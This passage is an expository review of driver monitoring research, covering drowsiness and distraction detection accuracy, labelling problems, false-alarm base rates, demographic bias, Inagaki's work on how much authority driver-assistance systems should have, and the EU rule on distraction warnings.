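Steering is the easiest of these to measure, because the car already records it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which governs drowsiness warnings in new vehicles, gives two signs of drowsiness. The driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in the lane varies more. The regulation exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 70 km/h, partly because steering in towns changes too much for existing technology to interpret. The wheel's movements also reveal little about the driver when a partially automated car is doing the steering.

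Published results for steering are also unreliable. When *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) re-ran earlier methods on open data, several results differed significantly from those in the original papers. The best of the four methods reached 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a random drowsy sample as drowsier than a random alert one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

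Signals from the body still work when the car is steering, but their meaning depends on why the person is tired. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of recordings of people tired by exercise, lack of sleep, long mental tasks or a monotonous drive. Tired people breathed faster after exercise, but drowsy people breathed more slowly on the monotonous drive. The baseline electrical conductivity of the skin, which rises with sweating, also moved in opposite directions. A detector trained on one kind of tiredness could therefore misread another. Across all four sets, drowsiness went with a faster but steadier heartbeat, shallower breathing and lower skin conductivity.

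Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Wang and colleagues consider it more accurate than the other body signals but impractical in real cars for now, because it is intrusive and sensitive to movement.

### Inagaki's sensors

The driver assistance system that Inagaki and his colleagues developed from 2004 to 2007, with Japanese government funding, combined many of these signals.

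An eye tracker and a head tracker together recorded where the driver was looking. Her gaze counted as a fixation when it stayed within about one degree for at least 100 milliseconds. A sensor measured blood flow at her earlobe, and software estimated her workload from how chaotic the flow was. A thermal camera took the temperature of the tip of her nose every second. Pressure-sensitive sheets on the seat recorded her posture twice a second, and the car logged her steering and pedal use 60 times a second. Video of her face and posture helped the researchers interpret the other measurements.

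Seat sensors could detect whether a driver was ready to brake. Inagaki imagined a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. She expects the system to do any braking, so she puts both feet on the floor. This changes how her weight presses on the seat, and a pattern-recognition program could distinguish her posture from that of a driver ready to brake. In another of his cases, a car is about to cut in front of the vehicle she is following. If she doesn't move her foot towards the brake, she may not have realised that the vehicle ahead could slow suddenly, or she may have seen the danger and left it to the cruise control. Her posture is the same either way, so the system can only guess the reason for it.

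Inagaki and his colleagues used a driver's side-mirror checks to predict lane changes. They studied drivers of large trucks with speed limiters, who often overtake vehicles that are only slightly slower and have to look repeatedly for a gap. Their model converted the number of mirror checks in the previous ten seconds into one of four levels of intent, from very low to high. It could detect a planned lane change a couple of seconds before the truck began to move across. A driver who changes lanes after a single glance would presumably be harder to predict.

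The hardest case was a driver who looks ahead while thinking about an urgent problem. High mental workload can cool the nose by reducing blood flow to it, and for some drivers this cooling was a good sign of workload. But the nose also cools when people are tense. To tell the two apart, the system had to combine nose temperature with pulse, head movement and eye movement, and account for how each driver normally reacted.

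Inagaki concluded that no "universal sensing methods" existed and that designers would first have to tune the methods to each individual. His paper describes what the sensors could detect but gives no error rates, so it shows that such inferences are possible but not how far a driver could rely on them.

### How well do detectors work on people they have never met?

A car maker cannot collect training data from everyone who will buy the car, so the most useful test is on people who are absent from the training data. Many studies use an easier test, in which researchers cut recordings into short pieces, shuffle them, train the program on some and test it on the rest. Pieces from the same person then end up in both groups, so the program can score well by learning what that person looks like when tired. In a stricter test, researchers train the program on all participants but one, test it on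 that person, and repeat this for each participant.

*SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection* (2026) gives the clearest comparison because it tested the same program both ways. On brain signals from 21 people, the program was 97.5% accurate when tested on shuffled pieces of the recordings and 85.4% accurate when tested on people who weren't in its training data. On a second set of recordings, from 11 people, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 79%.

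A program can recover some of the loss by adjusting to a new person as it runs. In *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang, Han and colleagues, 2025), people drove in a simulator that made the car drift out of its lane at random moments. A program used three seconds of brain signals from before each drift to judge whether the driver was drowsy. Its average F1-score, which combines the share of "drowsy" verdicts that are right with the share of drowsy cases the program catches, was 67% on unseen drivers without adjustment and 82% with it. But for one of the 11 drivers, the score with adjustment was only 28%, slightly lower than without it.

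Cameras are more practical than electrodes, but programs that use them can do just as badly on drivers they haven't seen before. Ajayi and colleagues used video of four drivers, and their programs used only how far each driver's eyes were open and how this changed. The most accurate program was right 58% of the time on unseen drivers. They studied another more closely because it did best on drowsy cases. It was right 56% of the time, while always answering "drowsy" would have been right 53% of the time. For two of the four drivers, it did worse than always answering "drowsy". It caught 94% of one driver's drowsy sequences, but it was wrong more than half the times it called her drowsy.

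Another team had reported 96% accuracy on the same collection of videos, but without keeping the drivers used for training and testing separate. The two results differ for several reasons, including that the other team analysed the whole video and that Ajayi and colleagues could train on only three drivers at a time. Four drivers are too few to show what cameras can achieve, but the results do show that a detector can score very well on drivers it was trained on and still be close to guessing on new ones.

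### What counts as the right answer?

These scores all depend on researchers knowing who was really drowsy. Researchers can't measure drowsiness directly, so they use a substitute measure, and each one has its own errors.

The simplest way to judge a person's state is to ask them. The European Commission's regulation uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). A car must warn the driver by level 8 and may do so at level 7. But sleepy people can misjudge themselves, and the question may wake them up a little. In one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, drivers rated themselves every five minutes, which is not often enough to catch a lapse of a few seconds.

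Observers can rate video of the driver's face instead, although they can only judge what is visible. Wang and colleagues found that the odds of a "drowsy" label were about 12 times higher with observer ratings or other outside criteria than with self-ratings. They took this as a sign that outside criteria are more sensitive, but warned that these might also produce more false positives. However, the two datasets with outside labels covered exercise and monotonous driving, while the two with self-ratings covered lack of sleep and mental tasks, so the difference could come from the kind of tiredness as much as from the kind of label.

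Jang and colleagues judged drowsiness by reaction time. They counted a driver as drowsy if her latest reaction and her average over the previous 90 seconds both took more than 2.5 times as long as when she was alert, and as alert if both took less than 1.5 times as long. Slow reactions are dangerous whatever their cause, so this is a sensible measure for safety. However, a driver who is wide awake but daydreaming also reacts slowly and could be counted as drowsy. The rule also leaves out the cases in between, which a detector on the road would have to judge.

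Some researchers use one signal to check another. In *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution*, the labels for the larger set of brain recordings came from PERCLOS, a measure of eye closure, so a perfect score would mean only that the program could reproduce that measure, including its mistakes. The program might also have been detecting the electrical traces that blinks leave in EEG. When the researchers removed the two electrodes nearest the eyes, accuracy on unseen people fell by only 2.4 percentage points, so the program did not depend mainly on those electrodes.

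Attention is even harder to verify. Euro NCAP defines distraction by where the driver looks. A driver counts as distracted after a single glance away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds, or after glances that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. Euro NCAP also distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracked only the head would miss a driver who glances down at her phone while facing forward.

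These definitions are easy to test because they refer to something visible. But Inagaki's preoccupied driver would pass as attentive because her eyes are on the road. The opposite error also occurs, when a driver looks away to check her mirrors before changing lanes and is judged distracted. Gaze shows where a driver could be getting information, but not whether she has taken it in. This limit matters for both the European rule on distraction warnings and the crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system.

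### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can give mostly false alarms, meaning warnings about a state the person is not in. The reason is that dangerous states are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A system divides an hour of driving into 1,200 windows of three seconds each. The driver is truly distracted in 1% of them, or 12 windows. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

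correct alarms = 12 × 0.90 = 10.8

false alarms = 1,188 × 0.02 = 23.8

The driver gets about 11 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so just under a third of the alarms are correct. Yet the detector classifies 98% of all windows correctly. A detector that never gave an alarm would classify 99% correctly, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a detector identifies a rare state.

The table changes one number at a time.

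| Change | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 23.8 | 31% |
| Detector catches 99% of distraction | 11.9 | 23.8 | 33% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.5% of other windows | 10.8 | 5.9 | 65% |
| Detector wrongly flags 5% of other windows | 10.8 | 59.4 | 15% |
| Driver is distracted 5% of the time | 54.0 | 22.8 | 70% |
| Driver is distracted 0.1% of the time | 1.1 | 24.0 | 4% |

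Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.5% doubles the share of alarms that are right, while catching more of the distraction barely raises it. Euro NCAP asks manufacturers to report the true positive rate, which is the 90% in this example. A driver can't judge from that figure alone how seriously to take an alarm. As the last row shows, nearly every alarm the most attentive drivers get is false, so they have the least reason to believe the system.

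Designers can reduce false alarms by having the system warn only after the detector flags two windows in a row. Errors tend to persist, because a reflection on glasses can last for minutes, so the chance of two consecutive wrong flags is higher than the 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) it would be if errors were independent. Waiting for the second flag also delays the warning by three seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres.

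Many test sets contain as many drowsy samples as alert ones, which hides how often a "fatigued" judgment would be wrong when fatigue is rare. In the main test in *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution* on people the program hadn't been trained on, it caught 84.8% of fatigued samples and correctly cleared 85.7% of alert ones. With equal numbers of each, 86% of its "fatigued" judgments were right. If a driver were fatigued only 5% of the time, about 24% of those judgments would be right at the same error rates.

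### Who gets more of the errors?

Average error rates can also hide differences between groups of people. If glasses raised the rate of wrong flags in the example from 2% to 4%, a driver who wore them would get about 48 false alarms an hour instead of 24, and fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

Almost all the participants in *In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* (2022) wore glasses, and reflections and frames made it hard for the software to locate their eyes. The review *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) cites several studies that found lower accuracy for people who wear glasses, but found that only 47% of studies using visible behaviour reported including anyone who wore glasses. Euro NCAP now requires systems to work with clear glasses, including those with thick rims. A system may stop working when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, but it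 must then inform the driver within ten seconds.

For skin tone, the best measurements come from general research on gaze. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five programs that estimate gaze from ordinary images. Software had sorted the people in the images into three groups, Caucasian, Asian and Afro-American, and a person had checked the results. On the first collection of images, all five made larger errors for the Afro-American group than for the Caucasian group. The average errors were about 10 to 12 degrees, and the gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. On a second collection, which the programs had not trained on, one program's gap grew to 4.4 degrees. At a distance of 75 cm, a gap of that size is almost 6 cm, which could affect whether a system judges that a driver is looking at the road or at the top of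 the dashboard. Differences between men and women were mostly smaller.

The training images included about nine times as many frames of Caucasian people as of Afro-American people. Akgül and colleagues tried three standard ways to compensate, such as giving the smaller groups more weight in training, but none reduced the gaps consistently. They suggest that poor contrast or lighting may make the eyes harder to read in some images, and extra weight cannot restore missing detail. The gaps may be larger or smaller in cars, because these images were taken elsewhere and a car's camera is fixed and often has its own infrared light.

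An earlier study, *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke, 2019), tested drowsiness detection programs trained on three widely used public datasets. The programs did well on held-out images from the same datasets, but their accuracy dropped substantially on a test set chosen to represent South African drivers better. Skin tone may explain only part of the drop, since the new images also differed from the training data in other ways. Ngxande and colleagues also sorted the test faces by similarity and marked where the programs failed, which can reveal a group the programs serve badly without assigning people to racial categories.

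There is little evidence on how age affects accuracy. Participants in the studies covered by the 2021 review typically averaged 28 or 29 years old, which could favour younger drivers. Yet the one study it describes that compared people above and below 40 found the system worked better for the older group. Systems may still make more errors with older drivers in practice because more of them wear glasses.

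Disability has received even less attention. The 2021 review names ethnicity, age, gender and glasses as neglected differences, but not disability. Euro NCAP's list of driver characteristics covers age, sex, height, skin tone and eyelid opening, but has no separate entry for disability. These systems are likely to misjudge some disabled drivers. A drooping eyelid can look like drowsiness, and eyes that point in different directions can confuse a gaze tracker. A driver who brakes with a hand control may keep both feet on the floor, which Inagaki's seat sensors would register as not being ready to brake.

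## What should the machine show or do once it has judged the person?

A wrong estimate does more harm when the machine responds to it more intrusively. Suppose a car mistakes a driver's squinting for drowsiness. If it shows her a drowsiness rating, she glances at the dashboard unnecessarily, but if it brakes to a halt on a motorway, someone may drive into the back of her. The table lists six things a car could do with the same estimate, starting with the least intrusive.

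| Response | Example | What the driver learns about the estimate | How she can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust silently | Cruise control keeps a longer gap | Nothing, unless she notices the gap and guesses the reason | She can change the gap, but not a rating she doesn't know about |
| Show the estimate | The dashboard rates her as drowsy | The estimate itself | She can disregard it, or reject it if the display allows that |
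| Ask | "You seem tired. Do you feel fit to drive?" | The estimate, if the question includes it | By answering |
| Warn | A chime, or "Take a break" | That something is wrong, and what it is if the warning names it | She can ignore the warning, but the estimate stays as it was |
| Offer to take over part of the task | "Shall I handle the steering?" | The estimate, if the offer gives the reason | By declining |
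| Take control | The car slows down and stops | That the car has found a problem, perhaps too late to dispute it | Only by overriding the car, if it lets her |

A more intrusive response doesn't necessarily give the driver more information. A car that lengthens its following distance and a car that suddenly stops can both leave her unsure why. How much the other responses disclose depends largely on their wording. For example, an offer to take over the steering discloses the car's estimate only if the message also says that the car has rated her as tired.

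Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, placed a car's responses on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of how much a computer decides by itself. At level 4 the computer suggests an action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts without asking and tells her less and less until, at level 10, it ignores her. Inagaki and Itoh also used an extra level, 6.5, where the computer acts at once but announces what it is doing, so it can handle an emergency without surprising her.

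These levels describe what the machine discloses about its own actions. A car at level 6.5 could announce that it is braking without revealing that it had judged the driver inattentive. The announcement would provide only robot-to-human transparency.

### Is it ever right to adjust silently?

Inagaki gave an example in which silence seems reasonable. A driver wants to overtake and keeps checking her side mirror for a gap. The system infers that she may not be watching the vehicle ahead, so it arms the automatic brakes. If that vehicle slows sharply, the car brakes without waiting for her to react. If nothing happens before she changes lanes, the system disarms the brakes, and she never learns that they were armed.

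Inagaki and Itoh put the silent arming at level 8, where the computer informs the person only if she asks. They argued that arming the brakes cannot surprise her and that a car that reports everything can be annoying. This is convincing for a single lane change, but the car might make the same judgement every time she overtakes, and she would never learn that she has a dangerous habit. It could tell her at the end of the trip, when the message would not distract her.

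Silent adjustment is harder to defend when the person has to anticipate what the machine will do. *Robot Inference of Human States* (2022), which covers robots that work in physical contact with people, distinguishes robots that respond to a person's inputs from robots that infer something about the person and adapt to it. It considers whether people can predict each kind. A worker can feel how hard she is pushing a robot arm, so she can learn how it responds to a push. If the arm also slows down whenever it infers that she is tired, she cannot learn that rule without some sign of what it has inferred.

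### Asking through the steering wheel

In a column in Japanese, Inagaki (2020) described a dilemma that designers face when a driver doesn't respond to a warning. If the system keeps warning her, the car may crash in the meantime, but if it stops the car at once, it will annoy a driver who was just about to respond.

Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, tried a middle course in a simulated car with partial automation. When the system predicted that the car would leave its lane within a second, it steered just enough to keep the car half a metre inside the lane marking and left the driver to return to the centre. If she did so within ten seconds, the system judged that she was supervising the automation. Otherwise, it judged that she had failed to supervise, steered to the centre itself and began to slow the car to a stop, which she could cancel by pressing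 the accelerator.

The partial correction serves as a wordless question to the driver and gives the system evidence about the driver without a camera, although the researchers filmed the participants to check the system's conclusions. They analysed data from 16 students, who each drove for an hour after lunch on a straight road, in a room warm enough to make them sleepy. Three raters judged the students' drowsiness from their faces on a five-level scale. At the top level, "extremely drowsy", the eyelids were almost closed or the head had tipped over.

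The system made 129 partial corrections, and the car never fully left its lane. As a test of drowsiness, however, the question worked badly:

| The system's conclusion | Driver extremely drowsy | Driver less drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| She failed to supervise | 12 | 18 |
| She was supervising | 21 | 78 |

The system missed 21 of the 33 cases of extreme drowsiness, and it was right by this standard in only 12 of the 30 cases where it concluded that a driver had failed. Of the 18 false detections, 11 are less serious than they look because the raters had put the driver just one level lower. The misses are more worrying because in 15 of them the system registered a steering action in time even though one of the driver's hands had slipped off the wheel from drowsiness. A very sleepy person can often react to a tug on the wheel, so her reaction shows that she can respond at that moment, not that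 she is fit to keep driving.

The tug also came late, because the system gave it only when the car was about to leave its lane. For the nine drivers it eventually judged to have failed after they became extremely drowsy, this took six and a half minutes on average. The tug revealed nothing to the students about their drowsiness, and they knew to steer back when they felt it only because the researchers had told them beforehand.

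### Inagaki's three layers and two kinds of authority

Inagaki's driver assistance system has three layers, which help the driver perceive the traffic, warn her, and take control. The system warns her when her behaviour and apparent intentions don't match the traffic. It takes control if the mismatch continues after the warning or if she has too little time to respond, in which case it can skip the warning.

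The machine decides when to move up a layer. Inagaki defended this with William Rouse's 1988 point that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most. A driver too overloaded to notice a lorry may also be too overloaded to accept an offer of help.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished two kinds of authority a machine might have: authority to decide and act when the person is unable to, and authority to prevent the person from doing what she wants. Inagaki saw no serious concern about the first but thought the second might be controversial.

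Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, linked these to two kinds of mistake. A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking, and the machine can do it for her. Or she may do something she should not, such as steering into an occupied lane, and the machine has to oppose her. Whether the machine is right matters more in the second case, because its decision conflicts with hers.

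The distinction is less clear in practice, because the machine has to estimate whether the driver is unable to act. A driver who doesn't brake may have fallen asleep, or she may have decided to steer around the obstacle. If the car brakes because it wrongly estimates that she is asleep, it overrules her, even though its designers authorized it only to help drivers who cannot act.

Both kinds of authority conflict with the principle that the person responsible for safety should remain in command. The Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Charles Billings defended a similar principle for aviation, partly because the user almost always knows more about the situation than the machine. Inagaki replied that this depends on the user. Airline pilots train throughout their careers, while most drivers get no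 training after they pass their test. Any driver's abilities can also vary from day to day and decline with age.

Regulators also objected that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could rescue them. According to Inagaki, this concern is why Japan at the time used automatic emergency braking to reduce the damage from a crash rather than to avoid the crash. He doubted that drivers would rely on such brakes, because they act for only a few seconds, which gives the driver no free time and no chance to step in if they fail. The argument doesn't extend to assistance that runs for hours, such as cruise control, because relying on it does free the driver to do something else.

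### A heavier wheel or a blocked manoeuvre?

Inagaki tested the second kind of authority on a lane change. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle watches a fast car pass in the next lane and begins to steer into the space behind it, without noticing that another fast car is coming. The system has inferred from her eye movements that she intends to change lanes, and a rear camera has detected the second car. A warning may come too late if that car is very fast.

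The system could respond with soft protection, which makes the steering wheel heavier but still lets the driver turn it. The resistance is meant to make her reconsider her view of the traffic. Hard protection locks the wheel or cancels her steering, so she cannot complete the manoeuvre.

Hard protection can startle a driver who doesn't understand why the car has stopped responding to her input. With soft protection, she can push through the resistance because she wrongly assumes, for example, that the system was reacting to a car that has just passed. She can feel the wheel resisting the manoeuvre, but the resistance doesn't show her the reason for it.

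Inagaki, Itoh and their colleagues studied these responses in driving simulators. In early experiments, Inagaki and Itoh found that automatic protection greatly reduced accidents, but participants who did not understand its purpose did not always appreciate it. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no support. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, and participants accepted a system that acted on its own as long as it could not surprise them. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) reported that warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe and that drivers' mistaken reasoning could undermine soft protection.

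*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning sound, soft protection and hard protection when another vehicle was in the driver's blind spot. Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two.

Later experiments give a better idea of the size of the difference. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh divided 40 drivers into four groups of ten. Each driver met four hazards while changing lanes, for a total of 40 dangerous lane changes per group. The adaptive system in the table made the steering wheel harder to turn when the driver could in principle see the other vehicle, and steered for the driver when it was in the blind spot.

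| Assistance | Collisions in 40 dangerous lane changes |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Heavier wheel (soft) | 10 |
| Automatic steering (hard) | 0 |
| Adaptive mixture | 5 |

Automatic steering was the safest, but drivers trusted the adaptive system more. The test favored automatic steering because the system could detect every hazard. The simulator also did not show the blind spot, so drivers who felt the wheel resist could not check whether the system was right.

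An earlier experiment with 48 drivers included some hazards that the systems could not detect, such as a fast car approaching from behind. Drivers had 39 collisions in 96 lane changes with the heavier wheel and 43 in 96 with automatic steering, so hard protection had no advantage. The drivers assumed both systems were completely reliable. Hard protection therefore depends on what the machine can detect, and drivers who don't know its limits may take risks it cannot protect them from.

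A machine can also detect one danger correctly and miss a greater one. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) argues that hard protection works well only if the machine's judgement is never wrong. He imagines a tanker full of petrol braking suddenly, too close for the driver behind it to stop in time. She might prefer to swerve and risk hitting the car in the next lane, but hard protection would keep her behind the tanker.

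*Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) examined whether drivers do better when they understand the system. Forty-two drivers took part in four weekly sessions, each with 168 dangerous lane changes in total. The researchers counted a crash whenever two vehicles came within a second of colliding. There were 77 crashes without assistance and 26 when drivers first used the adaptive system after reading a short manual. The number fell to 8 after training with an illustrated guide and to 0 after practical training.

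Every driver went through the sessions in the same order, so some of the improvement must come from practice, but the trust ratings are still informative. Drivers' trust in the system rose in the third session and dropped in the fourth, when they had no crashes. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Drivers may have learned where the system needed their help.

In this last experiment, the system acted when a driver turned the wheel more than about five degrees towards an occupied lane. It did not estimate the driver's attention. The results therefore show what a machine can achieve by resisting a mistake it has correctly identified. A system that intervened based on an estimate of attention would also be subject to errors in that estimate.

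### Can body signals tell a machine when to help?

Adaptive automation can also use body signals to judge when a person is overloaded and needs help. To show that this works, researchers have to separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of getting any help at all.

Wilson and Russell (2007) studied people operating simulated uncrewed aircraft. Software learned to recognise high workload from each operator's physiological signals, and the system made the task easier when workload was high. Operators did better with this help than when the same kind of help came at random times.

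The random condition matters because help can improve performance even when it is timed at random. Suppose operators hit 60% of their targets without help, 70% with help at random times and 80% with help timed by their signals. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole 20-point gain to the sensors, but 10 of those points came from the help itself.

Random timing is an imperfect control, because a system driven by body signals may switch more or less often than a random one, and the switching itself could affect performance. A yoked control avoids this problem by giving each person the same sequence of switches as someone in the main group, so the number and spacing of the switches are identical but the timing fits another person's state. In one experiment with this design, participants tracked a moving target while the task switched between manual and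 automatic control according to their own brain signals. Two other groups did the same task with yoked or random switches. Adapting to people's own signals improved their performance and lowered the workload they reported, so it mattered that the switches fit the individual.

A machine can also time its help by how well the person is doing. In an experiment on supervising several uncrewed vehicles, automation stepped in when a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. People noticed more changes and had a lower workload than with automation that did not adapt. This kind of trigger is also easier to explain than one based on brain signals. An operator can understand and check a message that she missed four of the last ten changes, but she cannot check an assessment based on her brain signals.

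The operator may change too. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* treats brain activity as something people can alter, and lets the system and its user adapt to each other. An operator who uses such a system for long enough might learn from its behaviour roughly when it classifies her as overloaded. But she might get this wrong, and a display could have shown her directly.

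These experiments support adapting to a person's state, but they don't show whether she benefits from knowing the machine's estimate of it. When control passes to the machine, she can see that the task has changed even if she isn't told why.

### Does it help people to see the estimate?

Testing robot-of-human transparency directly means showing people the machine's estimate and seeing what difference it makes. Maior, Wilson and Sharples (2018) did this for workload in *Workload Alerts*. They measured changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain using functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull, and used these measurements to give participants feedback about their workload during demanding tasks. They compared this with a standard method in which people stop during the task to rate their own workload.

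Rating themselves changed both how well people performed and how well they thought they had performed. Maior and colleagues found that the measured feedback followed the demands of the task more closely, helped people reflect on their actions as they worked, and did not harm their performance. Maior's doctoral thesis, *Real-time physiological measure and feedback of workload* (2017), also reports that the feedback did not increase workload. These findings ease Lyons's worry about giving people too much information, at least for these tasks. They also suggest that asking people about their state may disturb them more than showing them an estimate of it.

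However, the lack of harm doesn't show that the feedback helps. People thought more about their workload, but that is useful only if it leads them to act sensibly, for instance by putting off a less urgent job. Maior and colleagues left the question of how such feedback might change behaviour to future work, and their main conclusions don't cover stress or trust in the system.

It is also unclear how much people learned about themselves from the feedback. An estimate that closely follows the task's demands may be accurate but add little to what a person can already see from the task. It would be more valuable if it showed that an ordinary task was taking the person more effort than usual because they were tired.

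Research on drowsiness alerts offers indirect evidence. In one simulator study, people who drove late at night with one of six alert designs had slightly fewer lane departures caused by drowsiness than drivers without alerts, and their speed and lane position varied less. Alerts that escalated in stages improved on unassisted driving more than single-stage alerts did. This might be because a staged alert can show the driver how drowsy she is, not just that she is drowsy, or because it gives her more chances to notice it.

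A yoked control could separate these explanations. One group would see their own estimates, a second would see none, and a third would see estimates recorded from other people. All three would have the same sensors and get the same help. If the first group did better than the second but no better than the third, the display would be working only as a general reminder to take care. If the first group also did better than the third, people would be benefiting from accurate information about themselves. The third group would also show how readily people believe a wrong estimate, and whether being wrongly told they are overloaded causes them stress.

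## How are the two used in driving?

Drivers of partially automated cars learn about the car from dashboard icons, messages and the owner's manual, but they learn how it has assessed them mostly from warnings. Between warnings, they usually cannot see whether the car rates them as attentive or what the rating is based on.

### What the car tells the driver about itself

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is an unusually well-documented example because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two of them after fatal crashes. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot make rules. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers the car's displays, sensors and manual as well as the crashes.

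Ford's partial automation, BlueCruise, has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways, the driver may take her hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The dashboard shows a different icon for each mode, and an alert appears when she has to put her hands back. On the trip that ended in one of the crashes, the car gave this alert twice as it left hands-free mode, and the driver took hold of the wheel within two seconds both times. A short message about who is doing what, which is part of Lyons's teamwork model, can evidently work well.

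Many cars display the lane lines and vehicles that their sensors have detected. The driver has to compare this display with the road to find out what the car has missed. A mode icon is less informative because it stays lit as long as the system is running, whether or not the system has detected the lorry ahead.

Takeover requests have a similar weakness. A car can ask the driver to take over when it detects that the lane markings have disappeared, but not when it has failed to detect an obstacle. Partial automation therefore leaves the driver responsible for spotting hazards, and she needs to know beforehand which ones the car tends to miss. In terms of Chen and colleagues' levels, the dashboard mostly covers what the car is doing now, while any information about how well it will cope with what comes next is usually in the manual.

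Some cars also give no alert for changes they could easily detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested 14 systems for its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert when the driver unfastened her seat belt. BMW's system and one of Nissan's switched off silently when a key safety feature was disengaged. In each case, a driver could still believe the car was steering.

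Drivers can also misunderstand a change they cause themselves. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. She showed them a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on during this manoeuvre, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centring the car in its lane. Owners of every system tended to think theirs stayed on. The Tesla system does not resume until the driver reactivates it, so an owner who thinks it is still on could let go of the wheel when nothing is steering.

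The survey also suggests that drivers learn from how a car behaves, even when they cannot describe its behaviour correctly. Mueller used videos of the driver's car passing a trailer, which touched the lane line in one and weaved in the other, and asked owners whether they would put a hand on the wheel while passing. Compared with other owners, those whose systems allow some steering without switching off were 40% less likely to choose hands-free driving in the first case and 48% less likely in the second. Mueller attributes this to people becoming reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. However, the survey did not observe actual driving, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways.

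### The European rule on distraction warnings

European law now requires cars with or without partial automation to respond to a driver's inattention. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). New models have needed one since 2024. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) sets out the technical requirements.

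The rule defines distraction by where the driver looks and for how long. The low zone is the space below a plane that slopes 30° downwards from a standard position for the driver's eyes. It typically includes her lap, the footwell and the gear lever. It excludes the roof, the windscreen and windows with a 10° margin around them, and the areas more than 55° to her left or right. Manufacturers may add parts of these excluded areas to the zone.

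At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver once she has looked into the low zone for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h up to 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. In 3.5 seconds, a car travels 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h. Both limits may increase by 1.5 seconds, to 5 and 7.5 seconds, when something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings makes monitoring harder, provided that the conditions stay within the range the manufacturer has declared. Reflections on a driver's glasses might be an example.

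The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. The visual signal can be just a flashing symbol, and the manufacturer may use the same symbol for all attentiveness warnings. A driver who sees it might not know whether the car has rated her as distracted or drowsy, so a car can comply with the rule and offer very little robot-of-human transparency.

The driver can switch off either the warnings or the whole system, depending on what the manufacturer provides. This lets her stop repeated false alarms, which matter because even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it gives a warning. Whatever she switched off comes back on the next time she starts the car. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but sets no maximum rate.

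It is stricter about the monitor's failures. If the system has a permanent fault, or something blocks the sensor for more than a short time, the car must show a constant failure signal. This is robot-to-human transparency about the part of the car that watches the driver, and it makes the absence of a warning less ambiguous. But if the system temporarily cannot see enough of the driver's face, the manufacturer may explain this in writing instead of having the car display it, so a driver who sees no warning still can't be sure the monitor can see her. Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings are stricter here, because they give the car ten seconds to tell a driver that her dark glasses have stopped the monitor from working.

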